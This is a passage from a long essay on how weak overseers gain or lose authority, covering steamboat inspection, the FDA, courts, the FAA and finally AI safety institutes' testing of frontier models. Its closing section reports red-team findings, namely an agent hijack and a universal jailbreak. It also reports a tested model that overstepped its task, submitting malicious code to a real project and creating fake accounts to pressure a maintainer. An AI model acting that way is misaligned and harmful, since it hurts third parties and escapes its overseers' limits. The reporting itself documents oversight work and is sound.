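| 1833–1837, before the first law | 2.3 | 22.1 |
| 1839–1843, after the first law | 1.0 | 8.3 |
| 1848–1852, before the second law | 0.8 | 10.5 |
| 1853–1857, after the second law | 0.2 | 1.9 |

The death rate also fell by more than 60 percent after the weak 1838 law, so the 1852 law may not account for all of the later drop. Boats were becoming safer anyway as builders and crews learned from experience. Langlois and colleagues tried to separate the laws' effects from this trend and found no measurable effect from the first. To estimate the second law's effect, they projected the earlier pattern forward to 1860. From 1853 to 1860, explosions occurred at a little over a third of the projected rate, though the gap had narrowed by the end. A new kind of pump, which had spread just before 1852 and kept water flowing into the boilers while a boat was docked, may explain some of the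 difference. Still, the inspectors probably saved many lives.

### The FDA before and after two drug disasters

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let federal chemists act against mislabelled or adulterated products, but only after they went on sale. The chemists' bureau became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1933 its chief, Walter Campbell, made the case for a stronger law to Rexford Tugwell, a senior official in the Agriculture Department, which then housed the agency. The FDA's staff had collected examples of harmful products that it could not remove from the market, and its information officer, Ruth Lamb, turned them into a book, *American Chamber of Horrors*. The book helped win over women's groups that proved crucial in Congress, according to FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018).

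Even so, the bill made little progress for years. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the bill's supporters and opponents had settled most of their arguments by 1937, but Congress had stalled.

That autumn a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold a new infection drug, sulfanilamide, dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The mixture killed 34 children and 71 adults. The company had not tested it for safety, and no law required it to. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the FDA sent most of its 239 inspectors and chemists to track down the bottles. The agency could seize the medicine only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not.

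The Agriculture Secretary, Henry Wallace, reported to Congress that the deaths had been avoidable. Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* describes how he circulated photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died, whereas earlier accounts had stressed that one group of victims had seen a Black doctor. FDA officials took the opportunity to argue for licensing every new drug. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. Companies now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, although an application took effect automatically if the agency did not object in time.

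According to the FDA's history, the public outcry pushed the bill through and reshaped its sections on drugs. Congress had a bill it could pass quickly, and the deaths let the FDA add a power that would have been much harder to win in ordinary times. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter told WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA* that the sulfanilamide deaths did the most to bring about the requirement for approval before sale.

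Carpenter's history of the agency, *Reputation and Power* (2010), is mainly about why the FDA in particular gained power. He defines reputation as what different audiences, such as doctors, companies, members of Congress and the public, believe about an organisation's abilities and purpose. In 1937 the agency had a skilled field staff, a bill in Congress and allies outside Congress, and it could show that its inspectors had worked hard under a bad law. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette, in *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), that the public came to believe that the FDA "generally 'gets it right.'"

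During the 1950s the agency stretched its powers without new legislation. According to Reason Foundation, it insisted on approving package inserts and marketing brochures, and required new applications for lower-dose versions of drugs it had already approved. Its reviewers also began to ask whether a drug worked, reasoning that a useless treatment for a serious disease could not be called safe.

The second opening came from a disaster that happened mostly abroad. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined the FDA, found the safety evidence poor. She kept declaring the application incomplete to stop it from taking effect automatically. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000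 babies worldwide, and about 40 percent of them died around the time of birth. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States, where companies had given out the drug in trials.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over high prices, and by mid-1962 his colleagues had gutted his bill. In July the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story. In October President John F. Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which ended automatic approval and gave the FDA the power to judge whether drugs worked and to regulate clinical research. Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)* treats 1938 and 1962 as the two moments that made the modern agency.

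Congress used the alarm over thalidomide to write into law what the FDA's reviewers had already begun to do. The law's test of effectiveness would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug was unsafe but did work as a sedative. The law left out most of Kefauver's ideas for lowering prices.

### Deepwater Horizon and the limits of preparation

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) notes that new regulation is commonly said to follow a tragedy. The drug laws suggest, more usefully, that an overseer gains power after a disaster if it has prepared beforehand. The Factory Act of 1844 and the IAEA's Additional Protocol also drew on inspectors' experience of what they had been unable to see. But the overseer gained power in all these cases. A fair test would start from a list of disasters rather than laws, so that it included disasters after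 which the overseer gained no power.

The steamboat inspectors are themselves a counterexample. They soon asked for authority over freight boats, ferries and tugs, which the 1852 law had left out, and in 1856 they drafted a 28-section bill and took it to Congress. Three explosions in 1858 and 1859 killed 175 people. Mashaw notes that the House appears to have passed some of the inspectors' proposals in 1860, but the Senate did not take them up, and then the Civil War began. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, which could legally carry 376 people, exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 aboard. As many as 1,800 died, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. Congress did not extend the inspectors' authority until 1871.

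A disaster can also lead to an oversight body's abolition. The US Minerals Management Service (MMS), which the Interior Department set up in 1982, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them and inspected their rigs. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that staff in the MMS royalty office had accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with company employees. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting an oil spill that lasted 87 days. The MMS had approved the drilling plan without a detailed environmental review. A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the MMS to be broken up, and by October 2011 three separate bodies had taken over its work.

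The MMS had done some preparation. In June 2009 it proposed requiring offshore companies to adopt formal safety management programmes, and in October 2010 the agency that replaced it made a stronger version compulsory. An overseer's preparation seems to influence what a new rule contains, but its reputation seems to matter more in deciding who gets to enforce the rule.

The clearest difference between the FDA and the MMS is whom people blamed. In 1937 the law had left the FDA without the power to demand safety tests, and in 1962 one of its own staff had been right about thalidomide, so giving it more power was an obvious answer both times. The MMS already had binding powers and had used them badly, so giving it more would have looked absurd. It also had few supporters, since environmental groups distrusted it and the companies it worked with most closely did not want a stronger regulator.

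Blame doesn't always lead to abolition, though. In June 1904 the excursion steamer *General Slocum* burned in New York's East River, killing more than 1,000 people, a month after steamboat inspectors had passed it as safe. Voulgaris recounts that President Theodore Roosevelt fired the inspectors involved but kept the inspection service. Perhaps the service survived because the government could treat the failure as the fault of a few men. The MMS both earned money from drilling and policed it, so new staff would have inherited the conflict of interest. This explanation is plausible, but there are too few cases to prove it.

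Even the overseers that did gain power usually waited a long time for it:

| Overseer | First weak mandate | Binding or effective power | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat inspectors, passenger boats | 1838 | 1852 | 14 |
| FDA, safety of new drugs | 1906 | 1938 | 32 |
| FDA, effectiveness of new drugs | 1906 | 1962 | 56 |
| South Korea's constitutional review | 1948 | 1987 | 39 |
| Taiwan's constitutional court | 1947 | 1990 | 43 |

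The dates for Korea and Taiwan are less exact than the others because both countries formally had judicial review long before judges could safely use it. Mongolia's court and the MMS are left out because they had binding powers from the start. The steamboat inspectors had the shortest wait, at fourteen years, but hundreds of passengers died in that time, and the Senate committee's remedy had been available for twelve of those years.

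## When overseers were ignored, abolished or captured

Historians write more about oversight bodies that became powerful than about those that disappeared, so the methods of the successful ones may look more effective than they were. Suppose 20 of 100 weak overseers eventually gain authority, and that 16 of those 20 and 64 of the other 80 gave way on hard cases in their early years. One in five overseers then succeeded, whether or not they gave way, but a reader who studied only the 20 successes would see that most gave way and might conclude that it helped.

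The best-known failures can also mislead, because governments make news when they abolish a court but not when they ignore a committee. Alter, Gathii and Helfer (2016), in *Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa*, point out that most supposed backlashes against international courts never went beyond angry criticism. When governments revised the courts' founding treaties, they mostly expanded the courts' powers. A handful of failures can therefore show that a method doesn't guarantee an overseer's survival, but not how often the method fails.

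### Russia's Constitutional Court

Between 1989 and 1995, politicians in Moscow set up three bodies to check whether laws were constitutional. The first, the Soviet Constitutional Oversight Committee, was too weak for anybody to bother attacking. It could suspend a law for three months, but the law came back into force if the legislature did nothing in that time. *Why politicians want constitutional courts* (Thorson, 2004) describes how leaders of the Soviet republics feared that Mikhail Gorbachev would use the committee against them, and got most of their own laws exempted. The committee never filled its 25 seats, and it disappeared with the Soviet Union in 1991.

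Boris Yeltsin, then leader of the Russian republic, backed a much stronger court. Thorson argues that Yeltsin wanted to look more democratic than Gorbachev. The new Constitutional Court could strike down presidential decrees and take up some cases without waiting for a complaint. But Gorbachev had left office by the end of 1991, and without a rival to outdo, Yeltsin presumably had less use for the Court.

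The Court began boldly early in 1992 by striking down Yeltsin's decree merging the police and the security service. Yeltsin obeyed after the Court's chairman, Valery Zorkin, persuaded him to. In March the Court ruled against Tatarstan's planned referendum on its sovereignty, but Tatarstan held the vote anyway. The Court then spent 52 sessions on Yeltsin's ban on the Communist Party. It upheld the ban on the party's national bodies but not on its local branches, a compromise that many observers admired.

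Zorkin was less careful outside the courtroom. He commented on cases before the Court decided them, and in 1993 he repeatedly sided with parliament in its struggle with Yeltsin over who should run the country. Several of his colleagues wanted to concentrate on civil rights instead.

On 21 September 1993 Yeltsin dissolved parliament by decree and told the Court not to meet. The judges met the same day and, after three hours, declared, with four dissenting, that the decree was grounds for removing him from office. On 4 October the army shelled the parliament building. Yeltsin's chief of staff warned Zorkin that he might face criminal charges if he stayed on as chairman, so Zorkin resigned the post. Yeltsin suspended the Court on 7 October.

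It reopened in 1995 under a new law. Epstein and colleagues compared the subjects of its decisions before and after the suspension:

| Years | Separation of powers | Federalism | Individual rights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–93 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 29 |
| 1995–96 | 4 | 6 | 24 | 34 |

A tolerance-interval model estimates which rulings politicians would tolerate. Rulings on the separation of powers were dangerous in both periods because none could satisfy both Yeltsin and parliament. Rulings on federalism, the division of power between Moscow and the regions, were dangerous in 1992–93 but safe by 1995. Rulings on individual rights were safe throughout. By this classification, the first Court made 62 percent of its decisions on dangerous subjects, and the second made only 12 percent. Part of this drop comes from reclassifying federalism, but if federalism is counted as dangerous in both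 periods, the share still falls to 29 percent.

Some of the judges had become more cautious. One said the judges had refused a petition about the 5 percent threshold for winning seats in parliament because it arrived during the 1995 election campaign. They also had many other cases to choose from, since by 2001 the reopened Court had received some 40,000 petitions and considered 1,500.

But the new law had also stopped the Court from opening cases itself and made it easier for citizens to complain, so the mix of cases would probably have changed even if the judges had learned nothing. Epstein and colleagues also already knew the outcome when they estimated what politicians would tolerate, which makes it easier to find a pattern that fits.

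They concluded in 2001 that the second Court was faring much better. Later events make this look too hopeful. Zorkin became chairman again in 2003. In 2014 the Court took one day to approve the treaty annexing Crimea, and in 2020 it approved constitutional changes that let Vladimir Putin run for two more terms. The Court has survived for three decades, but it has hardly ever stopped a president from doing something he badly wanted to do.

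### Three African courts

Three regional courts in Africa began work in the 2000s, let individuals sue governments directly, and each infuriated a member state within a few years. Not all of them fell, so early confrontation alone is not enough to destroy a court. Alter and colleagues conducted more than 50 interviews to find out why the courts fared so differently.

The boldest ruling came from the Tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a bloc of 15 countries. Zimbabwe's government had told Michael Campbell, a white farmer, that it would take his land under President Robert Mugabe's land reform programme. Campbell sued in 2007, and 77 other white farmers joined him. When the Tribunal ordered Zimbabwe to leave Campbell's farm alone while the case was being considered, Mugabe's supporters kidnapped and beat Campbell.

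In Campbell v. Zimbabwe, decided in November 2008, the judges held that the government had denied the farmers access to the courts, discriminated against them by race and owed them compensation. Alter and colleagues think a ruling on access to the courts alone would have been a mostly symbolic victory, but the other two findings threatened the whole programme.

Mugabe called the ruling "absolute nonsense". The Tribunal twice found Zimbabwe in contempt and referred it to the bloc's heads of state, who could have imposed sanctions. But many people in the region revered Mugabe for his part in ending white minority rule, and Zimbabwe warned other governments, which had land disputes of their own, that "if it happens to us, it happens to you next".

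Zimbabwe first argued that the Southern African Development Community's Tribunal had never legally existed, but an outside expert rejected this claim. At a summit in August 2010, Mugabe then blocked the renewal of five judges whose terms were ending, which he could do because appointing judges required every government's consent. Only four judges remained, too few to accept new cases. In 2014 the bloc adopted a new protocol that lets only governments sue.

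In 2008 the court of ECOWAS, a West African bloc, ordered Gambia to free a journalist and pay him $100,000. While facing a second journalist's torture claim, Gambia proposed limiting the court's power to hear human rights cases. Legal experts from across the region advised against this, and the justice ministers agreed.

In November 2006 the East African Court of Justice stopped Kenya from seating members of a regional assembly without a proper election. Kenya proposed abolishing the court, but Uganda and Tanzania refused. Kenya also tried and failed to force out the court's two Kenyan judges. But within three weeks of the ruling, it had persuaded the other two governments to amend the treaty. The amendments created an appeals chamber, gave people only two months to sue and made judges easier to remove.

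| Court | Attacker | Effect on the court | Effect on the disputed ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| West African | Gambia | Kept its powers | Gambia ignored it |
| East African | Kenya | Survived with new restrictions | Kenya obeyed and held fresh elections |
| Southern African | Zimbabwe | Stopped working, then lost the power to hear private cases | Zimbabwe ignored it, but later made a small payment to avoid losing property in South Africa |

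Whether a court survives is evidently separate from whether governments obey it. Gambia failed to weaken the West African court but still ignored its judgment. Kenya punished the East African court despite obeying it.

Alter and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to how well each court's supporters could organise. ECOWAS officials followed the bloc's consultation rules and told judges and human rights groups about Gambia's plans, so eleven groups had time to object together. Kenya moved too fast for East Africa's well-funded law society to stop it. In southern Africa, the bloc's officials kept the Tribunal's supporters out of meetings, and several people told the researchers that some officials had helped Zimbabwe misreport the leaders' decision. The region's lawyers' association was short of money and was based in a different country from the Tribunal.

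Two simpler explanations are that Gambia is small and poor, and that no government wanted to defend torturing journalists. Alter and colleagues reply that Gambia's proposals looked modest and that people were suing other West African governments too, so those governments had reasons to agree. That is a fair point, but three examples are too few to separate the causes, because Gambia had the least influence, the worst case and the best-organised opponents all at once.

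A difference in the courts' rules on expired terms also mattered, and it is easier to assess. Judges on the West African court stay until their successors take office, so the court kept hearing cases when governments later took years to make appointments. The Southern African Tribunal had no such rule, apparently by mistake, and Mugabe exploited the gap.

### The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body

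The United States used much the same method against a far more established body. From 1995, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) heard appeals in trade disputes between governments. It had seven members, three of whom heard each case, and appointing a member required consensus among all WTO governments.

American officials from both parties had long complained that the Appellate Body invented obligations that governments had never accepted. They particularly disliked its rulings on how the United States calculated duties on unfairly cheap imports. In 2017 the United States began blocking all new appointments. By December 2019 only one member was left, whose term ended in November 2020.

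The seats have been empty ever since. By autumn 2025, a group of 130 governments had proposed about ninety times to start filling them, and the United States had refused every time.

A government that loses a dispute at the World Trade Organization can now block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. The United States did this after losing a case over its steel and aluminium tariffs in December 2022. Other governments have done the same, including Indonesia, which appealed that month after losing to the European Union over its ban on exporting nickel ore. The European Union, China and others have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States has not joined them.

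The Appellate Body had ample authority, and governments that lost cases usually changed their policies, though often slowly. This probably made it a more tempting target, since a government that ignores an overseer gains little by abolishing it. Blocking appointments was also easy for the United States, because it needed nobody else's agreement.

Milder rulings might have postponed the conflict, but they probably couldn't have ended it. American officials objected to particular rulings, but also to the way the Appellate Body treated its past decisions as precedent. To satisfy them, it would have had to give up much of what made it useful to other countries.

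### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ample legal power over Boeing, including the power to ground its planes, but it delegated much of the work of checking them to the company. The agency must approve the design of every new airliner, and it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of this work on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing chose and managed these employees itself. Eventually there were about 1,500 of them, and roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw their work.

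The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, so that it could move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated, up from 0.6, and it relied on a single sensor. The inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change, and that key FAA engineers did not know about it. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA's specialists would probably have demanded a closer review if they had fully understood the software.

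On 29 October 2018 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed into the sea, and all 189 people aboard died. In December, FAA staff estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, killing 157. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after China and the European Union had done so.

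In its final report in September 2020, the House transportation committee blamed the two 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's mistakes and secrecy and on the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight". FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of responding employees who carried out checks on the FAA's behalf reported undue pressure.

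This looks like capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. But Congress had pressed the FAA to delegate more, most recently in a law passed the same month as the Lion Air crash. The agency's acting head told senators in 2019 that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. As with the early factory inspectors, it's hard to tell how much of the leniency came from sympathy and how much from a small budget.

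The US Supreme Court knew what it was giving up in Marbury, but the FAA had delegated so much of the checking that it could no longer tell which of its concessions were dangerous.

The FAA has since taken back some of the work. In November 2019 it stopped letting Boeing give each new MAX its final safety approval. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, it barred Boeing from increasing production. It returned some of the final approvals to Boeing in September 2025. The FAA could do this because delegation had left its statutory powers intact.

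### Telling a concession from a surrender

The Southern African Tribunal might have lasted longer if it had ruled only on the farmers' access to the courts and postponed the question of land reform. *Living to Fight Another Day* (Dixon and Issacharoff, 2016) makes the general case for such deferral, in which a court delays the practical effect of its decisions to avoid a direct confrontation. A court can strike down a law from a future date, apply a new rule only to later cases, or let a government put a ruling into effect in stages. It can also decide a case narrowly while stating a broad principle.

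Dixon and Issacharoff find these methods in some of the most successful systems of constitutional review, including those of Germany, India, Colombia and Indonesia. These courts all survived, so we can't tell from them how many others deferred and then lost influence.

In 1967 India's Supreme Court held that parliament could no longer amend the constitution to take away fundamental rights, but it left earlier amendments in force, so the landowners who had sued got nothing. Parliament responded by amending the constitution to restore that power. In 1973, in Kesavananda Bharati, the Court accepted that amendment and let most of the government's land reforms stand. It also claimed a new power to reject any amendment that would destroy the constitution's basic structure.

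Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government retaliated the next day by passing over three judges from the majority to appoint a more sympathetic chief justice. The Court still used its new power against her. In 1975 it struck down an amendment that put her election beyond judicial review, and in 1980, when she was back in office, it struck down parts of another.

Deferral only helps if the court's position improves in the meantime, for example because it gains allies. Dixon and Issacharoff recount that when Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, tried to remove the chief justice in 2007, mass demonstrations by lawyers helped to get the judge reinstated. Tsai and Bugaric similarly argue in *Can Judicial Resistance Last?* that the law can protect democracy only up to a point, after which protecting it is up to the people.

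Critics object that the stronger actor learns from deferral that resistance works. The US Supreme Court's handling of school segregation supports them. The Court held segregated public schools unconstitutional in 1954, but a year later it told states to desegregate "with all deliberate speed" and set no deadline. In the 1963–64 school year, only about 1 percent of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. The share rose quickly only after Congress threatened in 1964 to withhold federal money. A strict deadline might have provoked open defiance, but the delay gave segregationists a decade to organise.

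A court that gives way too visibly may also lose its claim to be applying the law. The African judges told Alter and colleagues that they had stood firm because the law required it. Alter and colleagues add that standing firm was also a rational strategy, since giving in could have made people question why the courts existed. Dixon and Issacharoff themselves acknowledge that delay may only postpone an inevitable conflict.

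Because deferral only sometimes works, it would be useful to recognise a bad concession early. Delaney (2016) compares courts that avoid contentious issues, looking at when in a case they do so and how openly they admit it. The comparison of openness suggests asking whether the overseer put its finding on record. It also matters whether the overseer kept its jurisdiction and later used its power against the same actor.

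| Concession | Kept its jurisdiction | Recorded its finding | Later used the power against the same actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court, Marbury, 1803 | Mostly | Yes | Not while Jefferson was president |
| US Supreme Court, interracial marriage, 1956 | Yes | No | Yes, in 1967 |
| India's Supreme Court, constitutional amendments, 1973 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in 1975 and 1980 |
| India's Supreme Court, detention without trial, 1976 | No | No | No |
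| Russia's Constitutional Court, since 1995 | In part | Seldom | Rarely |
| East African Court of Justice, treaty changes, 2008 | Yes | Yes | In part |
| FAA, 737 MAX | Yes | No | Yes, after two crashes |

India's Supreme Court made the clearest surrender in the table in 1976. Indira Gandhi had declared an emergency and jailed her opponents without trial, and the court ruled by four votes to one that detainees could not ask any judge to review their detention. It did not formally overrule that decision until 2017. Only three years before the ruling, the same court had made one of the table's most successful concessions, so an overseer that has conceded skilfully may still surrender later.

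The East African court made a more careful concession. In 2008 it held that the governments had broken the treaty by rushing through Kenya's amendments without consulting the public, but it left the amendments in force and said only that governments must consult in future. The court still hears human rights cases, including some against Kenya, although the new appeals chamber has dismissed some cases under the two-month limit.

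The 1956 case shows the harm an overseer can do by making no finding. Virginia's courts had annulled a marriage between a white woman and a Chinese man under the state's ban on interracial marriage. The US Supreme Court, already facing uproar over school segregation, dismissed the appeal on a weak technical ground, and Virginia went on enforcing the ban. It convicted Richard and Mildred Loving in 1959, and their appeal led the Court to strike down such bans in 1967. The delay was a success if judged only by whether the Court later used its power, but it left couples in Virginia under the ban for eleven more years.

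Later use of the power is the most convincing evidence that a concession was strategic, but it comes too late to help anyone decide whether to concede. It also depends partly on luck. India's judges, for example, had time to recover because Indira Gandhi lost the 1977 election. Outsiders can check the overseer's jurisdiction and published findings straight away, though publishing a finding may provoke retaliation, as the Kesavananda ruling did.

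A deadline can also stop a concession from becoming permanent, provided that delay doesn't favour the stronger actor. In December 2005, South Africa's Constitutional Court held that same-sex couples had a right to marry. It gave parliament a year to change the law, after which the Court's own wording would take effect, and the new law came into force a day before the deadline. The Soviet Oversight Committee's suspensions, by contrast, lasted three months and then the old law returned, so the legislature only had to wait.

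## What access AI safety institutes have won from frontier developers

The FAA could take work back from Boeing because it kept its legal powers when it delegated that work. The government institutes that test advanced AI models have no such powers. Frontier developers give them access voluntarily, and events in September 2026 suggested that a developer's consent may not be enough if the developer's government objects.

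### The first agreements

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at its Bletchley Park summit, and the United States announced its own the same week. The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and standards. At the summit, leading developers agreed in principle that governments should test models before release (pre-deployment testing).

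The developers had not promised to hand over any particular model, though. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had yet to give the British institute early access. Anthropic shared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with it before the model's release that June. In August the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release.

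No legislature had given either institute a right to this access. President Joe Biden had ordered developers of very large models to report the results of their own safety tests to the government, but the order did not give officials access to the models. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Both institutes then changed their names. In February 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute (AISI), and ministers said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, and not on bias or free speech. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as a turn away from regulation and told CAISI to guard against burdensome foreign rules for American technology. But CAISI remained responsible for making voluntary testing agreements.

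In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of companies it had agreements with to five. It reported then that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That count is a fair measure of how often developers gave testers access, but it doesn't show whether any company changed a model as a result.

AISI has also grown to more than 100 technical specialists, as the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Several of these bodies use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. AISI still has no legal power to make a company share a model.

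### What a test involves

The agreements are mostly not public, but published tests show much about how they work. The developer usually keeps the model on its own computers and lets the testers use it remotely. The testers often want a version with its safeguards switched off, to learn what the model could do for someone who got around those safeguards. When AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

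Testing the safeguards themselves takes more cooperation. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given AISI prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of its misuse-monitoring system. Neither an ordinary customer nor an inspector with only the right to buy the finished product could get any of this.

No general rule sets how long a test lasts. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and described both assessments as preliminary because they had limited time and resources. A developer in a hurry can also share an early version and keep training it, so that the model the institutes test differs slightly from the one the public gets.

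The two institutes published reports on both of those models, but only after the companies had released them. Often the public learns of a test from the developer's system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. The institutes report security flaws to the developer privately, since publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. The developer then decides what to do. AISI wrote in its February 2024 approach to evaluations that it is not a regulator and that companies remain responsible for their decisions to release a model.

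### What the tests have changed

The best-documented fix came in 2025 from CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws and combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent. In some circumstances, an attacker could then control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

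AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. It also worked with CAISI to test Anthropic's safeguards, and the testers found a "universal jailbreak", a single method of getting the model to answer many kinds of forbidden question. Anthropic said this led it to restructure the safeguards instead of only patching the exploit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the British government's accounts, say AISI's pre-deployment tests found dozens of vulnerabilities in all.

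Most of this evidence comes from the institutes and the companies, which both want the partnership to look useful, but the details are specific enough to be believable. The fixes don't show how a developer would respond to an expensive request. A company that repairs a flaw in a day gives up very little, and it would rather AISI found the flaw than a criminal did, so in the compliance condition c is low and V is high. Asking the same company to hold back a profitable model for six months would be a much better test of authority.

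The tests can be dangerous. In July 2026 AISI discovered that models it was testing had acted against real people outside the test. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as was then its normal practice. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute found that no real-world harm resulted.

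AISI published an incident report on 4 August and tightened its monitoring and its isolation of the models. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of why the model had behaved that way. If AISI had hidden the failure, it would have had trouble asking developers to be open about theirs. But the incident also gave developers a defensible reason to hesitate to hand over a dangerous model with its safeguards off.

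### Executive Order 14409 and the June directive

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed the US government. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme along these lines:

1. The government develops classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses them to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
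2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building falls into this category.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get the model early.

The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. It also gives CAISI no role by name. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work and need only consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the head of NIST. CAISI had spent two years building relationships with developers, but the order made an intelligence agency responsible for deciding which models matter most.

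Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The department was worried that users could get around the models' guardrails, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The directive barred foreigners from using either model, and Anthropic took both offline for everybody. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban chaotic and thought it might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

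OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it introduced the model to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government had asked for this. According to Stratfor, OpenAI added that it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. The same day, Anthropic said the Commerce Department had cleared Mythos 5 for a small set of approved organisations. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch for OpenAI. The government later lifted its controls on Anthropic's models too.

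Officials finished the voluntary framework by their deadline at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a set of cybersecurity assessments that developers may choose to undergo. The administration has not published it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a campaign group, is suing to obtain it.

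### Whether this is licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the fullest version of the argument. Conner argues that the White House now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who can have it early and when the public can buy it, as a licensing authority would, but without a statute from Congress. No single step created a licence, but a developer that has watched the government force Anthropic's models offline will treat the next request as an order.

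People who disagree with Conner about much else have come to the same view. In June 2026, *What Should Be Done*, from FAI, a think tank on the political right, argued that the supposedly voluntary programme was really involuntary.

Conner's larger complaint is about secrecy. An ordinary licensing law specifies which products need a licence and how companies can challenge a refusal. In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026), Conner points out that outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A president could in theory favour one company over its rival without outsiders being able to prove it.

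"Licensing" seems a fair description of June, when two companies changed their launches because of what the government did or asked. It is less certain for the period since August, because the framework's terms are unknown and a developer may simply want the government's help finding flaws. OpenAI also waited only 12 days for its broad launch. Conner accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them, but objects to a president having this power without published rules or court review.

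### The 17-day interruption

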